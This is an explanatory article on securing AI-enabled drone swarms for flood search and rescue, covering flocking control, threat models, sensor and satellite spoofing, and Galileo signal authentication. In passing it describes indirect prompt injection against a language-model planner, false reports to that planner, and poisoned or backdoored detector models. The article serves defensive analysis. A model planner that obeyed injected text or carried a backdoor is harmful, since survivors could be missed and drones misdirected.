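# Securing drone swarms that use artificial intelligence

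## What an AI-enabled drone swarm is made of

A drone, or uncrewed aerial vehicle (UAV), is an aircraft with no crew on board. A drone swarm is a group of drones that coordinate by exchanging data and adjusting to one another, so an operator can direct the group without steering each aircraft. Proposed civil uses include search and rescue, firefighting, inspection and delivery. An AI-enabled swarm uses components trained on data for part of the work, such as recognising people in camera images, helping a drone find its position, choosing how the drones move relative to one another, or planning the mission. Securing such a swarm means keeping it from doing harm when an attacker feeds it false data, takes control of one of its drones or tampers with a trained component.

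Drones in a light show are not a swarm in this sense. A ground computer plans every path beforehand and monitors every position, so the whole display depends on one machine (Schilling, Schiano and Floreano, 2020, *Vision-based Drone Flocking in Outdoor Environments*). Swarm researchers try to remove that dependence. *Outdoor flocking and formation flight with autonomous aerial robots* (2014) presented the first outdoor swarm of ten flying robots that needed no central computer.

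### Ten drones over a flood

*Drones forge aerial lifeline for flood-hit villages in south China* (闫, 2026) describes two large drones that circled over Guangxi as flying mobile-phone base stations after torrential rain had cut off ground access. Cargo drones took three to four minutes to reach places that were a two-to-three-hour round trip by rescue boat.

Suppose ten small drones search such an area for stranded people. Each has four rotors, a receiver for GPS or another satellite positioning system (GNSS), motion sensors, a camera, a radio and a small computer. An operator at a ground station marks out the area, the swarm divides it into cells, and the drones search each cell and report anything that looks like a person. *Integrated Sensing, Communication and Control enabled Agile UAV Swarm* (2026) explains that sharing data extends each drone's view beyond its own sensors and helps the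 swarm locate survivors more accurately. The swarm must also reconcile the reports, because survivors move and two drones may report the same person. *Managing Context and Communication in Distributed Agentic UAV Swarms* (2026) used this problem as a simulated test case, in which the drones had to compare observations to decide whether the swarm had already counted a person.

The ten drones form a cyber-physical system. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its glossary entry *cyber physical systems*, defines this as a system "integrating computation with physical processes", whose behaviour depends on both parts. When a gust pushes a drone over the flood, the motion sensors register it and the software changes the motor speeds. A wrong coordinate in the software can push the drone off course just as a gust can. Shrestha, Ababneh and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive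 Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies*, count the hardware, software, network link, ground control station and cloud servers as components of one system, in which the failure of one may cause the rest to fail.

### One control cycle

*Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2026) describes four steps that the swarm repeats throughout the flight. Drone 4 of the ten, for example, first reads its satellite receiver and motion sensors to get its position and velocity. Second, it sends this state to the other drones by radio and receives theirs. Third, it uses their messages to calculate their positions and velocities relative to its own. It might find that drone 5 is 12 metres to the east and closing at a metre per second, while drone 3 is 30 metres behind. Finally, it works out its own command, a speed and a direction,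 independently of what the others decide.

The command goes to the autopilot, the onboard software that estimates the drone's state and keeps it stable. The documentation of PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, describes a chain of three parts. An estimator combines sensor readings to compute the drone's state, such as its tilt. A controller compares that state with the desired one and computes a correction. A mixer translates the correction into a command for each motor and keeps those commands within limits. Unless a further check stops it, this chain will also fly the drone steadily to a wrong destination.

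Real swarms depart from the four steps in ways that matter when assessing their security. *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms* (Verdoucq, Trendafilov and colleagues, 2025) describes ten drones flown outdoors near Bordeaux in April 2025. Under the swarm's decentralised rules, each drone responded to only two neighbours, but the drones' proprietary flight system required them to send their positions to a ground station and receive commands through it. A review of the algorithm alone would have missed the station. Schilling and colleagues did without the radio exchange by having each of their three drones find its neighbours with its own cameras.

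### Progress, separation and cohesion

The command in the fourth step has to reconcile three goals. Progress takes the drone towards its destination, separation keeps it clear of other drones and obstacles, and cohesion holds the group together. *A Minimalistic 3D Self-Organized UAV Flocking Approach for Desert Exploration* (2024) describes the classic flocking rules, which have alignment instead of progress. Under alignment, each drone turns towards the average heading of its neighbours.

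Schilling and colleagues compute one velocity for each goal and add the three into a total $\mathbf u$:

$$\mathbf u = \mathbf s + \mathbf c + \mathbf m$$

The separation term $\mathbf s$ points away from the neighbours, the cohesion term $\mathbf c$ towards them, and the migration term $\mathbf m$ towards the next waypoint. For a drone with $n$ neighbours, the cohesion term is

$$\mathbf c = w\,\frac{\mathbf d_1 + \mathbf d_2 + \dots + \mathbf d_n}{n}$$

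where $\mathbf d_1$ to $\mathbf d_n$ are the neighbours' positions as seen from the drone, and $w$ is a weight. The pull therefore grows as the group spreads out. The other two terms have weights of their own, and a last step cuts the total to a maximum speed without changing its direction. Schilling and colleagues chose weights of 7 for separation and 1 for each of the others, to hold the drones about 2 metres apart. In three outdoor flights the average distance came out at 2.3 to 2.4 metres and the closest approach at 1.37.

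The weights set a compromise between terms that can conflict. If a church tower stands between drone 4 and its next cell, the progress term points toward the tower, the separation term points away from it, and the cohesion term points toward the other nine drones. The weights determine whether the drone clears the tower, and Yao and colleagues observe that designers tune them for normal conditions. The sum also includes positions supplied by other drones, so an error in one drone can spread to its neighbours.

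Tuning also determines how strongly the swarm reacts as a whole. Verdoucq and colleagues varied the weight on alignment and found that the swarm responds most to a disturbance at settings between loose milling and tight parallel flight. When they sent an intruding drone at the swarm, it turned or opened up and recovered its order within about six seconds. They add that this sensitivity also makes the swarm more vulnerable to measurement errors, so a setting that helps against an intruder may do harm when position data are poor.

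### Where AI enters

Nothing described so far needs AI. The cycle runs on formulas that an engineer can read and check.

The most obvious place for a trained component is the camera. A detector, typically a neural network trained on labelled pictures, marks the parts of an image that look like a person. *A Joint LLM and Optimization Agent Solution for Drone Scheduling* (2026) characterises such a detector by two probabilities for each type of terrain: $p_{\text d}$, the chance that it reports a victim who is there, and $p_{\text f}$, the chance that it reports one who is not. The second matters a good deal, because most cells are empty. Take invented figures: one cell in fifty holds a person, $p_{\text d}=0.9$ and $p_{\text f}=0.05$. After a report, the probability that somebody is really there is

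$$\frac{0.02\times 0.9}{0.02\times 0.9+0.98\times 0.05}\approx 0.27$$

If a second drone also reports a person in the same cell, and its errors are independent of the first drone's, the probability rises to about 0.87.

Drones also use cameras to navigate. Schilling and colleagues trained their detector to find other drones, used each drone's apparent size to compute its distance, and passed the results to a tracking filter that estimated positions and velocities. The neural network's output feeds the separation term directly, so a missed detection can cause a collision rather than just a gap in the search, as it would when looking for people.

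A learned policy replaces the formula itself with a rule, produced by training, that maps observations to actions. In work from 2019, Schilling and colleagues trained a network to imitate a flocking algorithm and produce movement commands directly from camera images. It worked in indoor leader-follower tests, but the whole network had to be retrained whenever the task or the drones' appearance changed. They gave this as one reason for separating detection, tracking and control in their later system. The separation also helps security assessors because it gives them intermediate values to inspect, such as distance estimates, which a network that maps images directly to commands does not provide.

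The top layer is the language-model planner, a large language model, with or without vision, that chooses tasks or commands for the drones. In *A Joint LLM and Optimization Agent Solution for Drone Scheduling*, the planner receives the count of confirmed victims, past detections, current tasks and the flight status of every drone, and it pairs idle drones with cells in each scheduling cycle. In *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) let language models fly drones by calling functions such as "take off". The models did not close any control loops, and their only information about the aircraft was the telemetry they requested.

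Anomaly detectors monitor the swarm's other parts by comparing what a drone reports or does with what normal operation would produce. For example, a drone's reported position may disagree with the distances that neighbouring drones measure. *Secure UAV Swarms in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes running such detection both on the drones and on nearby relay drones or ground stations. Some detectors are trained, and others use fixed formulas.

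These components work at very different speeds. *Online Flocking Control of UAVs with Mean-Field Approximation* (2021) reports that on small drones, attitude control, which keeps the aircraft level, typically runs above 250 hertz (cycles per second), while flocking commands and messages between drones run at 5 hertz.

| Component | Speed | Standing in civil use, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot, with no AI | Samples motion sensors at 1,000 Hz and publishes readings at 250 Hz in PX4 | Routine |
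| Image recognition | About 5 Hz on the drones of Schilling and colleagues | In use |
| Camera-based navigation aids | Same cameras, same rate | In use on single drones; mainly research between swarm members |
| Learned coordination policy | In practice the rate of the rule it replaces, 2 to 5 Hz in the swarms above | Mainly research |
| Language-model planner | 0.6 to 3.1 seconds per turn (median, by model) for Ramos Silva and Burke | Prototypes |
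| Trained anomaly detector | No faster than the data it compares | Mainly research; simple fixed checks on battery and radio link are routine |

A drone flying at 5 metres per second covers 2 centimetres between two sensor readings, a metre between two analysed images, and 3 to 15 metres while a language model completes one turn. The last range is based on median turn times, and Ramos Silva and Burke found no upper bound. They also asked models to make a simulated drone hover for about ten seconds, and only 26 of 110 trials came within two seconds of that target. A language model can reasonably decide which part of the search area a drone covers next, but a faster component has to keep the drone from hitting obstacles.

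A California county has deployed a team of five firefighting drones under one operator, according to Tom's Hardware's *California county deploys autonomous firefighting drones with 500-gallon foam payload*. Language-model planners are much further from deployment. Ramos Silva and Burke ran all 27 of their scored real-aircraft trials in a netted cage, below a 3-metre ceiling, with a safety pilot holding a switch that could cut the motors.

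### Accidents and adversaries

Safety means that the drones do no harm, whatever the cause. Security concerns harm that somebody intends, and robustness is the ability to keep working through noise, wind, delay and lost messages. Ramos Silva and Burke define security more narrowly, as preventing an unauthorised party from giving commands. That definition is too narrow for the flood search, because someone could use a false satellite signal or a misleading image to send a drone where they want without giving it a command. The measures for safety and security overlap but are not the same. A geofence, a boundary that the software stops a drone from crossing, protects the people outside it whether drone 4 strayed because of a bug or an intruder, but a login on the ground station does nothing about the bug.

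Robustness to large errors is not enough to protect a swarm from attacks. The detector used by Schilling and colleagues sometimes mistook line-shaped clutter for a drone, but mostly for a single image, and their tracking filter reliably discarded such brief detections. Unlike clutter, an adaptive attacker can find out what the defence tolerates and stay within those limits. Wang and colleagues describe attackers who introduce a position error gradually, and compromised drones (swarm members whose software, keys or data an attacker controls) that behave correctly when they join the swarm and attack it later.

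The figure of 0.87 for two matching reports has the same weakness. It holds only if the two detectors err independently, and drones running identical software may well mistake the same piece of debris for a person. Somebody who wants to mislead the search would look for such shared mistakes. Shrestha and colleagues cite work in which subtle changes to the input deceived deep-learning sensors, which could make a drone swerve around an obstacle that does not exist. An error rate measured on ordinary images is therefore a poor guide to the error rate on images chosen by an opponent.

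### Restarting and disconnecting in flight

An office computer that misbehaves can usually be restarted or disconnected from the network. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), which covers systems that control physical equipment, accepts rebooting as a normal response in information technology but warns that even a momentary outage may be unacceptable in physical systems. A quadcopter is an extreme case because it stays level only while its software keeps correcting the motors. ArduPilot's *Independent Watchdog and Crash Dump*, a documentation page for another open-source autopilot, describes a timer that restarts the processor when the code hangs, which in flight "may or may not save the vehicle". On the ground, recent versions of the software by default will not arm the motors while a crash record from a serious fault is still in memory.

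Disconnecting a suspect drone also carries risks. If the operator cuts drone 4 off from the network because its messages seem false, it keeps flying. The other nine no longer receive its position, which their separation terms need, and the operator may be unable to call it back. What drone 4 does next depends on its fallback, the simpler behaviour that a system switches to when it no longer trusts a component or its data. Ramos Silva and Burke set their ArduPilot and PX4 aircraft to land on losing the link, which is suitable for flying in a cage. Over a flood, a drone that lands may come down in the water or on the people the swarm is looking for. Flying home requires trustworthy position data, which the attack may have targeted. Continuing with the stored plan keeps the search going but leaves a suspect aircraft in the air.

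NIST writes, "Any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable." A swarm therefore cannot have the same automatic reaction to every alarm, because a reaction that is harmless before take-off can be dangerous in flight. Shrestha and colleagues treat an emergency as a separate flight phase, with predefined procedures that either recover the drone or land it as safely as the nearby buildings, drones and people allow. The operator of the ten drones would have to choose the landing places before launch and later check that the water has not covered them.

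## Working out what an attacker could reach

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can reach. To write one for the ten drones over the flood, an assessor maps every path along which data reaches the aircraft and lists what each AI component reads, stores and commands. The assessor then compares those lists with the kinds of access an attacker might gain. For each match, the assessor records the physical harm the attack could cause and judges how strong the evidence is that it works.

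A threat model starts with the attacker's aim, because that determines which harms matter. Suppose looters want one street left unsearched until they have emptied its houses. They need to make four cells look searched and empty, which doesn't require crashing or stealing a drone, so a threat model concerned only with hijacking would miss them. *Defense-in-Depth at the Perception-Reasoning Interface of LLM-Centric Agentic UAV Swarms* (Homaei, Emami and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker by the parts of the system they can read and change, the keys they hold, the defences they know about, and how far they can alter the data. The looters might hold no keys, know the drones only from the maker's brochure, and control only what a camera sees from above. An employee of the firm that trained the detector would be quite different on all four counts.

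### Following the data

Each drone receives satellite signals, captures images with its cameras, and measures its movement with motion sensors. It gets its neighbours' positions and the operator's orders by radio. The drones send sightings of people to the ground station, and if a language-model planner runs there, it turns those sightings into new tasks for the drones. Between flights, maps, software updates and model files are loaded onto the drones, and recorded images are copied off. If the developer trains on those images, they become an input to later versions of the detector.

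ASSURE's *Illustrate the Need for UAS Cybersecurity Oversight & Risk Management* (2025), a report by a university alliance for the US Federal Aviation Administration, argues that general cybersecurity frameworks are necessary for drones but insufficient, because they do not single out the points where software meets the physical world. Those points dominate a drone's attack surface (all the points at which an attacker could influence it), and a data-flow diagram that starts at the radio leaves some of them out.

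The diagram should record the route of each piece of data as well as its source. In the simulated swarm of Homaei and colleagues, drones collect data packets from sensors on the ground, and a language model decides which sensors to visit from their reported backlogs. One check works out how many packets must have arrived at a sensor since the last report:

$$\text{arrivals} = \text{new backlog} - \text{old backlog} + \text{packets collected}$$

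A reported backlog must be false if it implies an impossible number of arrivals. This check works only because the count of packets collected comes from the drones' own receipts, over a separate link. An attacker who controlled both the reported backlog and this count could make them agree. The flood swarm has the same problem if drone 4 reports that it searched a cell and also supplies the flight track meant to confirm it.

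The next table lists what each AI component depends on.

| Component | Live inputs | Training data | Model file | Memory | Tools | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person detector | Camera images | Labelled aerial pictures | On every drone | Usually none | None | Sightings, for the operator and planner |
| Camera navigation | Camera images, motion readings | Labelled pictures of drones and landmarks | On every drone | Recent positions in the tracking filter | None | Distances and positions, for separation |
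| Learned coordination policy | Own state, neighbours' messages or images | Simulated or recorded flights | On every drone | None, or a short history | None | Speed and direction, for the autopilot |
| Language-model planner | Sightings, telemetry, maps, operator's text | Large text collections, chosen by the model's developer | Ground station or supplier's server | Past reports and decisions | Functions that assign cells or command flight | Tasks for all ten drones |
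| Anomaly detector | Messages, positions, measured distances | Recordings of normal flights | Drones or ground station | Running averages | Perhaps power to exclude a drone | Alarms |

Memory is easy to overlook. The planner that Homaei and colleagues tested keeps its last five rounds of reports, decisions and costs in memory, so a false report can still influence decisions after the attacker stops sending it.

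### Four kinds of access

An attacker can influence the drones' surroundings or radio signals without logging in to anything. To join the radio network, the attacker must get the other drones to accept its messages, which normally requires a key. An attacker who controls one drone also gets its keys, its model files and its place in the swarm. One who supplies software or data acts before take-off and may never come near the flood.

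Keys are easier to lose than that order suggests. *Chained Attacks on Drone-Based Federated Learning* (2026), a testbed study of drones that train a shared model by exchanging updates, treats stolen credentials as a realistic starting point for an attack. An attacker may get them from a downed drone, the supply chain, an insider or careless loading of keys by radio. Using a stolen key is also cheaper and less risky than flying a rogue drone into the swarm. *Securing Unmanned Devices in Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a survey, warns that a captured drone is valuable because swarm members trust one another implicitly. If one of the ten drones ditches in the water and nobody recovers it, the operator should treat its keys as stolen.

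| Component | Surroundings or radio signals | Joining the network | Controlling one drone | Supplying software or data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person detector | A misleading scene hides or invents a person; rescuers miss someone or take a boat to an empty roof | Forged sightings send boats to the wrong place | Drone reports its cells empty; a survivor waits | All ten drones miss the same kind of victim |
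| Camera navigation | Misjudged distance; collision with a drone or building | False shared positions mislead drones that combine them with images; collision | Wrong positions passed to neighbours; collision | The same misjudgement on every drone; several collisions |
| Learned coordination policy | False position data pull a drone off course, over people or into an obstacle | An invented neighbour makes drones swerve into an obstacle | False movements push the group off course | Policy turns dangerous in a situation the attacker chose |
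| Language-model planner | Misleading text or images redirect the search; survivors wait | False battery reports keep a weak drone flying until it falls | Plausible false reports leave a district unsearched | Bad tasks for all ten, such as a route that ends over water with no charge left |
| Anomaly detector | Disturbed readings make an honest drone look guilty; it lands in the flood | Forged messages discredit an honest drone, with the same result | Small errors stay below the alarm; the drone goes on misleading its neighbours | Detector ignores the attacker's data; a collision comes without warning |

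The last column deserves attention even though it is not directly about flying. The figure of 0.87 for two matching sightings assumes that the sightings are independent. One altered model file copied to ten drones removes that independence, and adding more drones does not restore it.

Access also determines how well each defence works. Homaei and colleagues rank attackers from weakest to strongest. The weakest can only change reports in transit, and checks on a report's origin stop them. An attacker who controls the software that writes the reports passes those checks, but may contradict the physics of the radio link or the battery. One who alters only the backlog avoids that contradiction but still faces the arrivals check above. The strongest attacker stays within everything the checks allow, so the defender can only limit the damage. The team tested each check against an attacker who could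 already beat the earlier ones. A single weak attack would have failed at the first check and left the others untested.

### What a signature proves

Encryption keeps outsiders from reading a message. A signature or authentication tag lets the receiver check that the message came from a holder of the right key and has not been changed. *SensorGuard-RV* (Noori and Shepherd, 2026) applies both protections to individual sensor readings. Its hardware fetches a value from an accelerometer, encrypts it and attaches a tag before ordinary software can access it. A special processor instruction then releases the value only if the tag is correct and the packet is not a replay. The process takes 52 microseconds, but the test system's estimated power rose from 118 to 368 milliwatts. Noori and Shepherd list physical attacks on the sensor and "manipulation of the measured physical quantity" as out of scope.

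No better cipher would change that. Let $x$ be the true quantity, such as the drone's acceleration, and $z$ some outside interference. In a simplified version of the model that Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, use for sensor faults, the sensor produces

$$y = f(x) + g(z)$$

where $f$ is the response its maker intended and $g$ an unintended one. The hardware then computes a tag $T$ from the reading and a secret key $k$:

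$$T = \mathrm{MAC}_k(y)$$

The receiver repeats this calculation and compares the results. The calculation doesn't use the true value $x$, so if interference has shifted $y$, the tag will protect the shifted value. Xiao and colleagues define a sensor's integrity as its measurement correctly reflecting the physical quantity. In cryptography, integrity means that data have not changed since somebody signed them, so a drone can have cryptographic integrity even when its sensor measurements are wrong.

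A staged scene is worse, because the sensor works as it should. If the looters put a dummy on a roof across town, the camera records a real object and $g(z)$ is zero. The error occurs when the detector classifies the dummy as a person. Xiao and colleagues leave such deceptions out of their review because none of them exploits a weakness in the sensor. Physical attacks are also hard to recognise afterwards. *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of resilience in cyber-physical systems, notes that such attacks require no digital break-in and often look like natural disturbances.

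Signatures are still useful against tampering inside the drone. *Secure Safety Filter* (2025) points out that compromised drivers or data buses can also falsify readings, with the same effect on the drone's flight. A threat model should therefore record the cause of a false reading separately from its effect. A false tilt reading may call for protected hardware if a driver or bus was compromised, but for comparison with evidence the attacker does not control if the sensor itself was deceived. Comparison has limits too, and Xiao and colleagues conclude that none of combining several sensors, feedback control or intelligent perception is a complete defence.

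### Ordinary flaws with the same result

Malware on drone 4 could delete the drone's sightings before it sends them, or a misleading pattern on a roof could stop the detector from making any. In either case, the operator would see an empty cell.

If every line of code were correct and every file genuine, the malware would have nothing to exploit, but the pattern would still work, because the weakness lies in what the detector learned. An engineer can patch a faulty line of code, but there is no equivalent repair for the learned weakness. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks, that the widely used learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs found in cryptography, and that developers adopt many defences because they appear to work.

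Drones have many security flaws that don't depend on AI and remain when AI is added. Shrestha and colleagues describe database attacks that could alter flight paths or switch off no-fly zones, tampered firmware that gives an attacker control of the whole aircraft, and injected code that falsifies sensor readings. They also note that in 2011 a virus spread by removable drives at Creech Air Force Base in the United States and recorded the keystrokes of pilots flying military drones.

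Prompt injection falls between the two groups. It is text in a model's input that the model wrongly treats as an instruction. Vassilev and colleagues compare it with SQL injection, an older attack on databases, because both depend on data and instructions sharing one channel. Database programmers can pass data separately from instructions, but a language model receives the mission orders and the words on a survivor's sign in the same input, so the planner needs protection outside the model.

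### NIST's classes of attack on machine learning

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which they happen, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The person detector is predictive AI, which classifies or estimates, and the planner is generative AI, which produces text or other content. In December 2026, NIST's page for the taxonomy still listed the March 2025 edition, with no successor.

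The taxonomy has three main classes of attack on predictive systems. In evasion, the attacker alters the input to a trained model so that it gives a wrong answer. In poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself during training. A backdoor is a type of poisoning that leaves the model behaving normally until a chosen pattern appears, and it usually requires control of both the training data and the live input. Privacy attacks recover information about the training data or the model. In model extraction, for example, an attacker queries a model until they can build a working imitation of it.

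Generative systems are vulnerable to many of these attacks and to others. In direct prompting, the user is the attacker. In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants malicious text in something the model will read. This is the more likely danger for a planner with a trusted operator. Supply-chain attacks reach a model through the data, software or ready-made models that its developer obtained from others.

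An attacker may aim to make a system unavailable, make it produce wrong results, or extract private information. With generative AI, the aim may also be to get around restrictions on harmful use. The taxonomy includes energy-latency attacks, in which inputs make a neural network use more time or energy. On a drone, the extra energy use shortens the flight. *Securing Unmanned Devices in Critical Infrastructure* also describes attackers who set out to drain a drone's battery.

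Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks, in which the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals, the most practical kind. White-box attacks assume full knowledge and serve mainly as a worst-case test. But someone who recovers drone 4 from the water may have the model file, so white-box attacks are an ordinary risk for a swarm unless the hardware protects that file.

The taxonomy classifies attacks by their effect on the model, not on the aircraft. "Integrity violation" applies equally to a detector that mistakes a dog for a goat and one that overlooks a church tower. The assessor therefore has to work out what harm each error could cause.

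### Whether the swarm needs AI at all

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It gives owners and operators of critical infrastructure four principles for adding AI to operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment.

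- **Understand AI.** Staff should know the risks, including models that grow less accurate over time and false alarms that distract operators, and should keep the skills to work without the AI. Language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".
- **Consider its use.** Owners should ask whether AI suits the task better than other technology, and whether an established method would do. They should also control access to their data and require suppliers to disclose embedded AI and let the operator disable it.
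- **Establish governance and assurance.** Somebody must be answerable for each system. Testing should move from simple set-ups to realistic ones with real hardware before the AI enters service, and owners should set thresholds for returning to non-AI methods.
- **Embed oversight and failsafes.** Owners should keep an inventory of AI components, log their inputs and outputs, involve people in critical decisions, and plan how to bypass an AI that fails.

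A threat model should start with the question in the second principle, because a component left out of the system needs no defence. In its summary of the guidance, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2025) advises integrating AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks. In the flood search, the person detector easily meets this condition because one operator cannot watch ten video streams. The case for a learned coordination policy is weak, since the separation and cohesion formulas already keep drones apart in outdoor flights. A language-model planner might help if orders arrive as free text from several rescue services, but an ordinary program is enough to divide a rectangle into cells.

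Much of the remaining guidance from CISA and its partners applies directly to drones. The component table above serves as the recommended inventory, and a switch that lets the operator turn off an AI feature is as useful on a drone as in a waterworks. The guidance also recommends comparing false alarms with how often the real event occurs. This is the calculation used earlier to show that a good detector's report meant a 27 per cent chance of a survivor.

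Other advice depends on time and a separation between systems that a swarm does not have. The agencies prefer sending data out of the control network to a separate AI system that has no standing access to that network. In their example, a model predicts a generator's failure 30 days ahead, which leaves people ample time to arrange the repair. A drone closing on its neighbour has to use the camera's output immediately, on board. The planner can follow the advice more closely because it can run on the ground with copies of the reports and propose tasks, which a simpler program then checks.

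An operator can approve a new search cell but not every movement command, because ten drones each receiving five commands a second would require fifty decisions a second. One person also cannot fly ten drones by hand if the AI fails, so the swarm has to fall back on simple automatic behaviour instead of manual control. The drones also carry their cryptographic keys and model files over strangers, without the fence that protects a power station's controllers.

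A later notice is more relevant to the planner. In May 2026, CISA (2026) announced joint guidance on AI agents, which are systems that choose and carry out actions. The risks it named include excessive privileges, unexpected behaviour and unclear accountability.

### Grading the evidence

The component-by-access table lists possible threats, which do not all justify the same spending on defense. A useful grading separates threats shown on flying aircraft, threats shown in simulation or on a test bench, and threats supported only by argument.

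| Threat | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| False satellite signals | ASSURE reproduces counts of planes that experienced them | Flying aircraft |
| Malware in drone ground systems | Creech Air Force Base, 2011 | Operational system, through an ordinary flaw |
| Use of stolen drone credentials | *Chained Attacks on Drone-Based Federated Learning* | Test bench |
| False reports to a language-model planner | Homaei and colleagues | Simulation |
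| One altered model file disabling ten drones together | Follows from their identical software | Argument |

Neither of two famous incidents should determine a grade by itself. Shrestha and colleagues state that an attacker used jamming and false satellite signals to capture a US RQ-170 military drone, but *Secure Safety Filter* says only that the signal "was believed to be maliciously manipulated". Shrestha and colleagues also cite a 2012 drone crash in South Korea that killed one person, for which satellite interference was being investigated as a possible cause.

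Flight tests can also prove less than they seem to. Homaei and colleagues point out that Tariq and co-workers flew three drones to test a defence against satellite spoofing, but injected the false signals in software instead of transmitting them. The test shows how the navigation software reacts to false data, but not whether a transmitted signal would get past the receiver. An attack on a sensor may work across a laboratory bench but fail against a moving drone. For attacks on sensors, Xiao and colleagues also ask how much the attacker must know beforehand, from what distance the attack works, and how expensive and bulky the equipment is.

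Vassilev and colleagues describe poisoning attacks as difficult to mount in the real world, but list documented cases against Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and the VirusTotal malware service. None of these cases involves drones, so the evidence needs a label showing that it comes from other fields. Because all three systems kept learning from new data after release, the cases are most relevant to a swarm that retrains on data from its own flights, and much less relevant to one whose models stay fixed.

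Defences should be graded the same way. *Securing Unmanned Devices in Critical Infrastructure* examined 235 studies in full and excluded 35 because they offered only theory, with no simulation, hardware test or experiment. It also cites a review of AI-based intrusion detectors whose accuracy often exceeded 99 per cent but fell substantially on data from another source. Better evidence is hard to obtain, partly because attacking aircraft, even one's own, raises legal problems. The ASSURE team had to change its planned tests because of rulings during the approval process. DARPA's SABER programme is building red teams for AI-enabled military equipment, which are groups authorised to attack a system to find its weaknesses.

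A threat with a low grade should stay in the model, because the decision to defend against it also depends on how much time and money the defence takes. Checking the signature on a model file before take-off takes little time, so the operator should do it even though the claim that ten drones could fail at once so far rests only on argument. Fitting every motion sensor with new cryptographic hardware costs more and should wait until the operator knows that an attacker could reach the wiring.

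## Protecting position and navigation data

A satellite receiver needs two kinds of data to find its position. *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions* (European Space Agency [ESA], 2026) describes them as the navigation message, which carries information from each satellite, and the ranging measurement, which is the time the signal took to arrive. The receiver multiplies that time by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite, then uses several such distances to calculate its position. The signals are faint when they reach the drone, and civil GPS signals carry no proof of who sent them. A nearby transmitter can therefore drown them out (jamming) or send false signals that the receiver accepts as real (spoofing).

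A jammed receiver usually loses its position or reports a poor signal, so the drone's software can detect the problem and rely on other sensors. Defending against jamming therefore mostly means preparing to fly without satellites. A spoofed receiver keeps reporting a position that looks normal, so the drone has to detect the attack before it can respond. Jamming can also be partial. RNTF's *Galileo ONSMA impacted by jamming* (2026) summarises measurements by the Finnish Geospatial Research Institute during real jamming in eastern Estonia, where the receiver never lost the satellites completely but its position became less accurate.

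### The Hong Kong drone show

Writers on drone swarms most often cite a jamming incident from 2018, when 46 of 100 drones fell into Victoria Harbour during a light show at Hong Kong's Wine and Dine Festival. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Dozens of Drones Crash after GPS Jammed Causing HK$1M in Damages* gives the date as Saturday 27 October. The shows on the previous two evenings had gone to plan.

The organisers blamed GPS jamming by an outside party. Anthony Lau of the Hong Kong Tourism Board said that the drones had technology to return them to their take-off point, but that the signals were so strong that many "just dropped from the air" (South China Morning Post, *HK$1 million in damage caused by GPS jamming*). He also said that an initial police investigation had ruled out hacking (South China Morning Post, *Drone display at Hong Kong Wine & Dine Festival cancelled*). *Hong Kong Drone Light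 Show Goes Wrong* (Smith, 2018) reports that experts doubted sabotage because only some of the drones lost contact. Weak GPS reception in parts of the harbour, or the phones of thousands of spectators, might also have caused the failure. Deliberate jamming is plausible, but these reports identify no culprit, cite no recording of the interference and do not suggest spoofing.

Rex Ngan, who founded a Hong Kong drone association, told the newspaper that the drones landed on the water when they detected a signal interruption. If he is right, the drones were destroyed because their fallback worked as programmed, which matters more to a swarm designer than who interrupted the signal.

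### Authenticated signals

Galileo, the European Union's satellite system, has signed its civil navigation messages since 24 July 2025. Each satellite embeds cryptographic data in the message, and the receiver checks it with the help of a public key, according to *Galileo to be the first GNSS to offer authentication service worldwide*, an announcement by EUSPA, the EU agency that runs the service. A drone therefore holds no secret that an attacker could extract after a crash. EUSPA says the service, called OSNMA, does not prevent spoofing or jamming but makes spoofing significantly harder.

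The signature protects the message but not the signal's travel time. A genuine message that arrives 40 nanoseconds late still passes the check, although the receiver places that satellite 12 metres too far away. A second Galileo service, the Signal Authentication Service, addresses this gap by encrypting the ranging signal. On 16 September 2026, five satellites transmitted the new signal for two hours, and receivers in Norway and the Netherlands used it to find their positions. The Norwegian receivers were at Jammertest, an annual event where the authorities broadcast real jamming and spoofing signals so that manufacturers can test their equipment. ESA expects validation in 2027, before the service becomes operational.

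Until then, a civil drone can authenticate only the Galileo messages. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* announces a future extension to GPS navigation data, but for now a receiver that uses both systems still relies on unsigned GPS messages. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) also permits uses that affect human safety only if certified or otherwise legally approved systems complement the service. A swarm flying over stranded people falls outside those terms if authentication is its only protection.

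A failed authentication check does not prove spoofing. In the Estonian measurements, jamming alone caused authentication failures for individual satellites. If a drone treated every failure as spoofing, a jammer could trigger the response intended for false signals.

### Checking a position against the drone's own motion

An autopilot can check a satellite position even without a cryptographic signature. Between satellite readings, its estimator uses the motion sensors to predict the drone's position, then compares the prediction with the next reading. Engineers call the difference the innovation, and a typical autopilot rejects a reading whose innovation exceeds a threshold.

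Motion sensors cannot replace the satellites for long, because their errors accumulate. A constant acceleration error $a$ produces a position error of $\tfrac12 at^2$ after time $t$. With an error of 0.05 metres per second squared, that is 2.5 metres after ten seconds and 90 metres after a minute. The estimator must therefore keep using satellite positions to correct its estimate, and a patient attacker can exploit these corrections.

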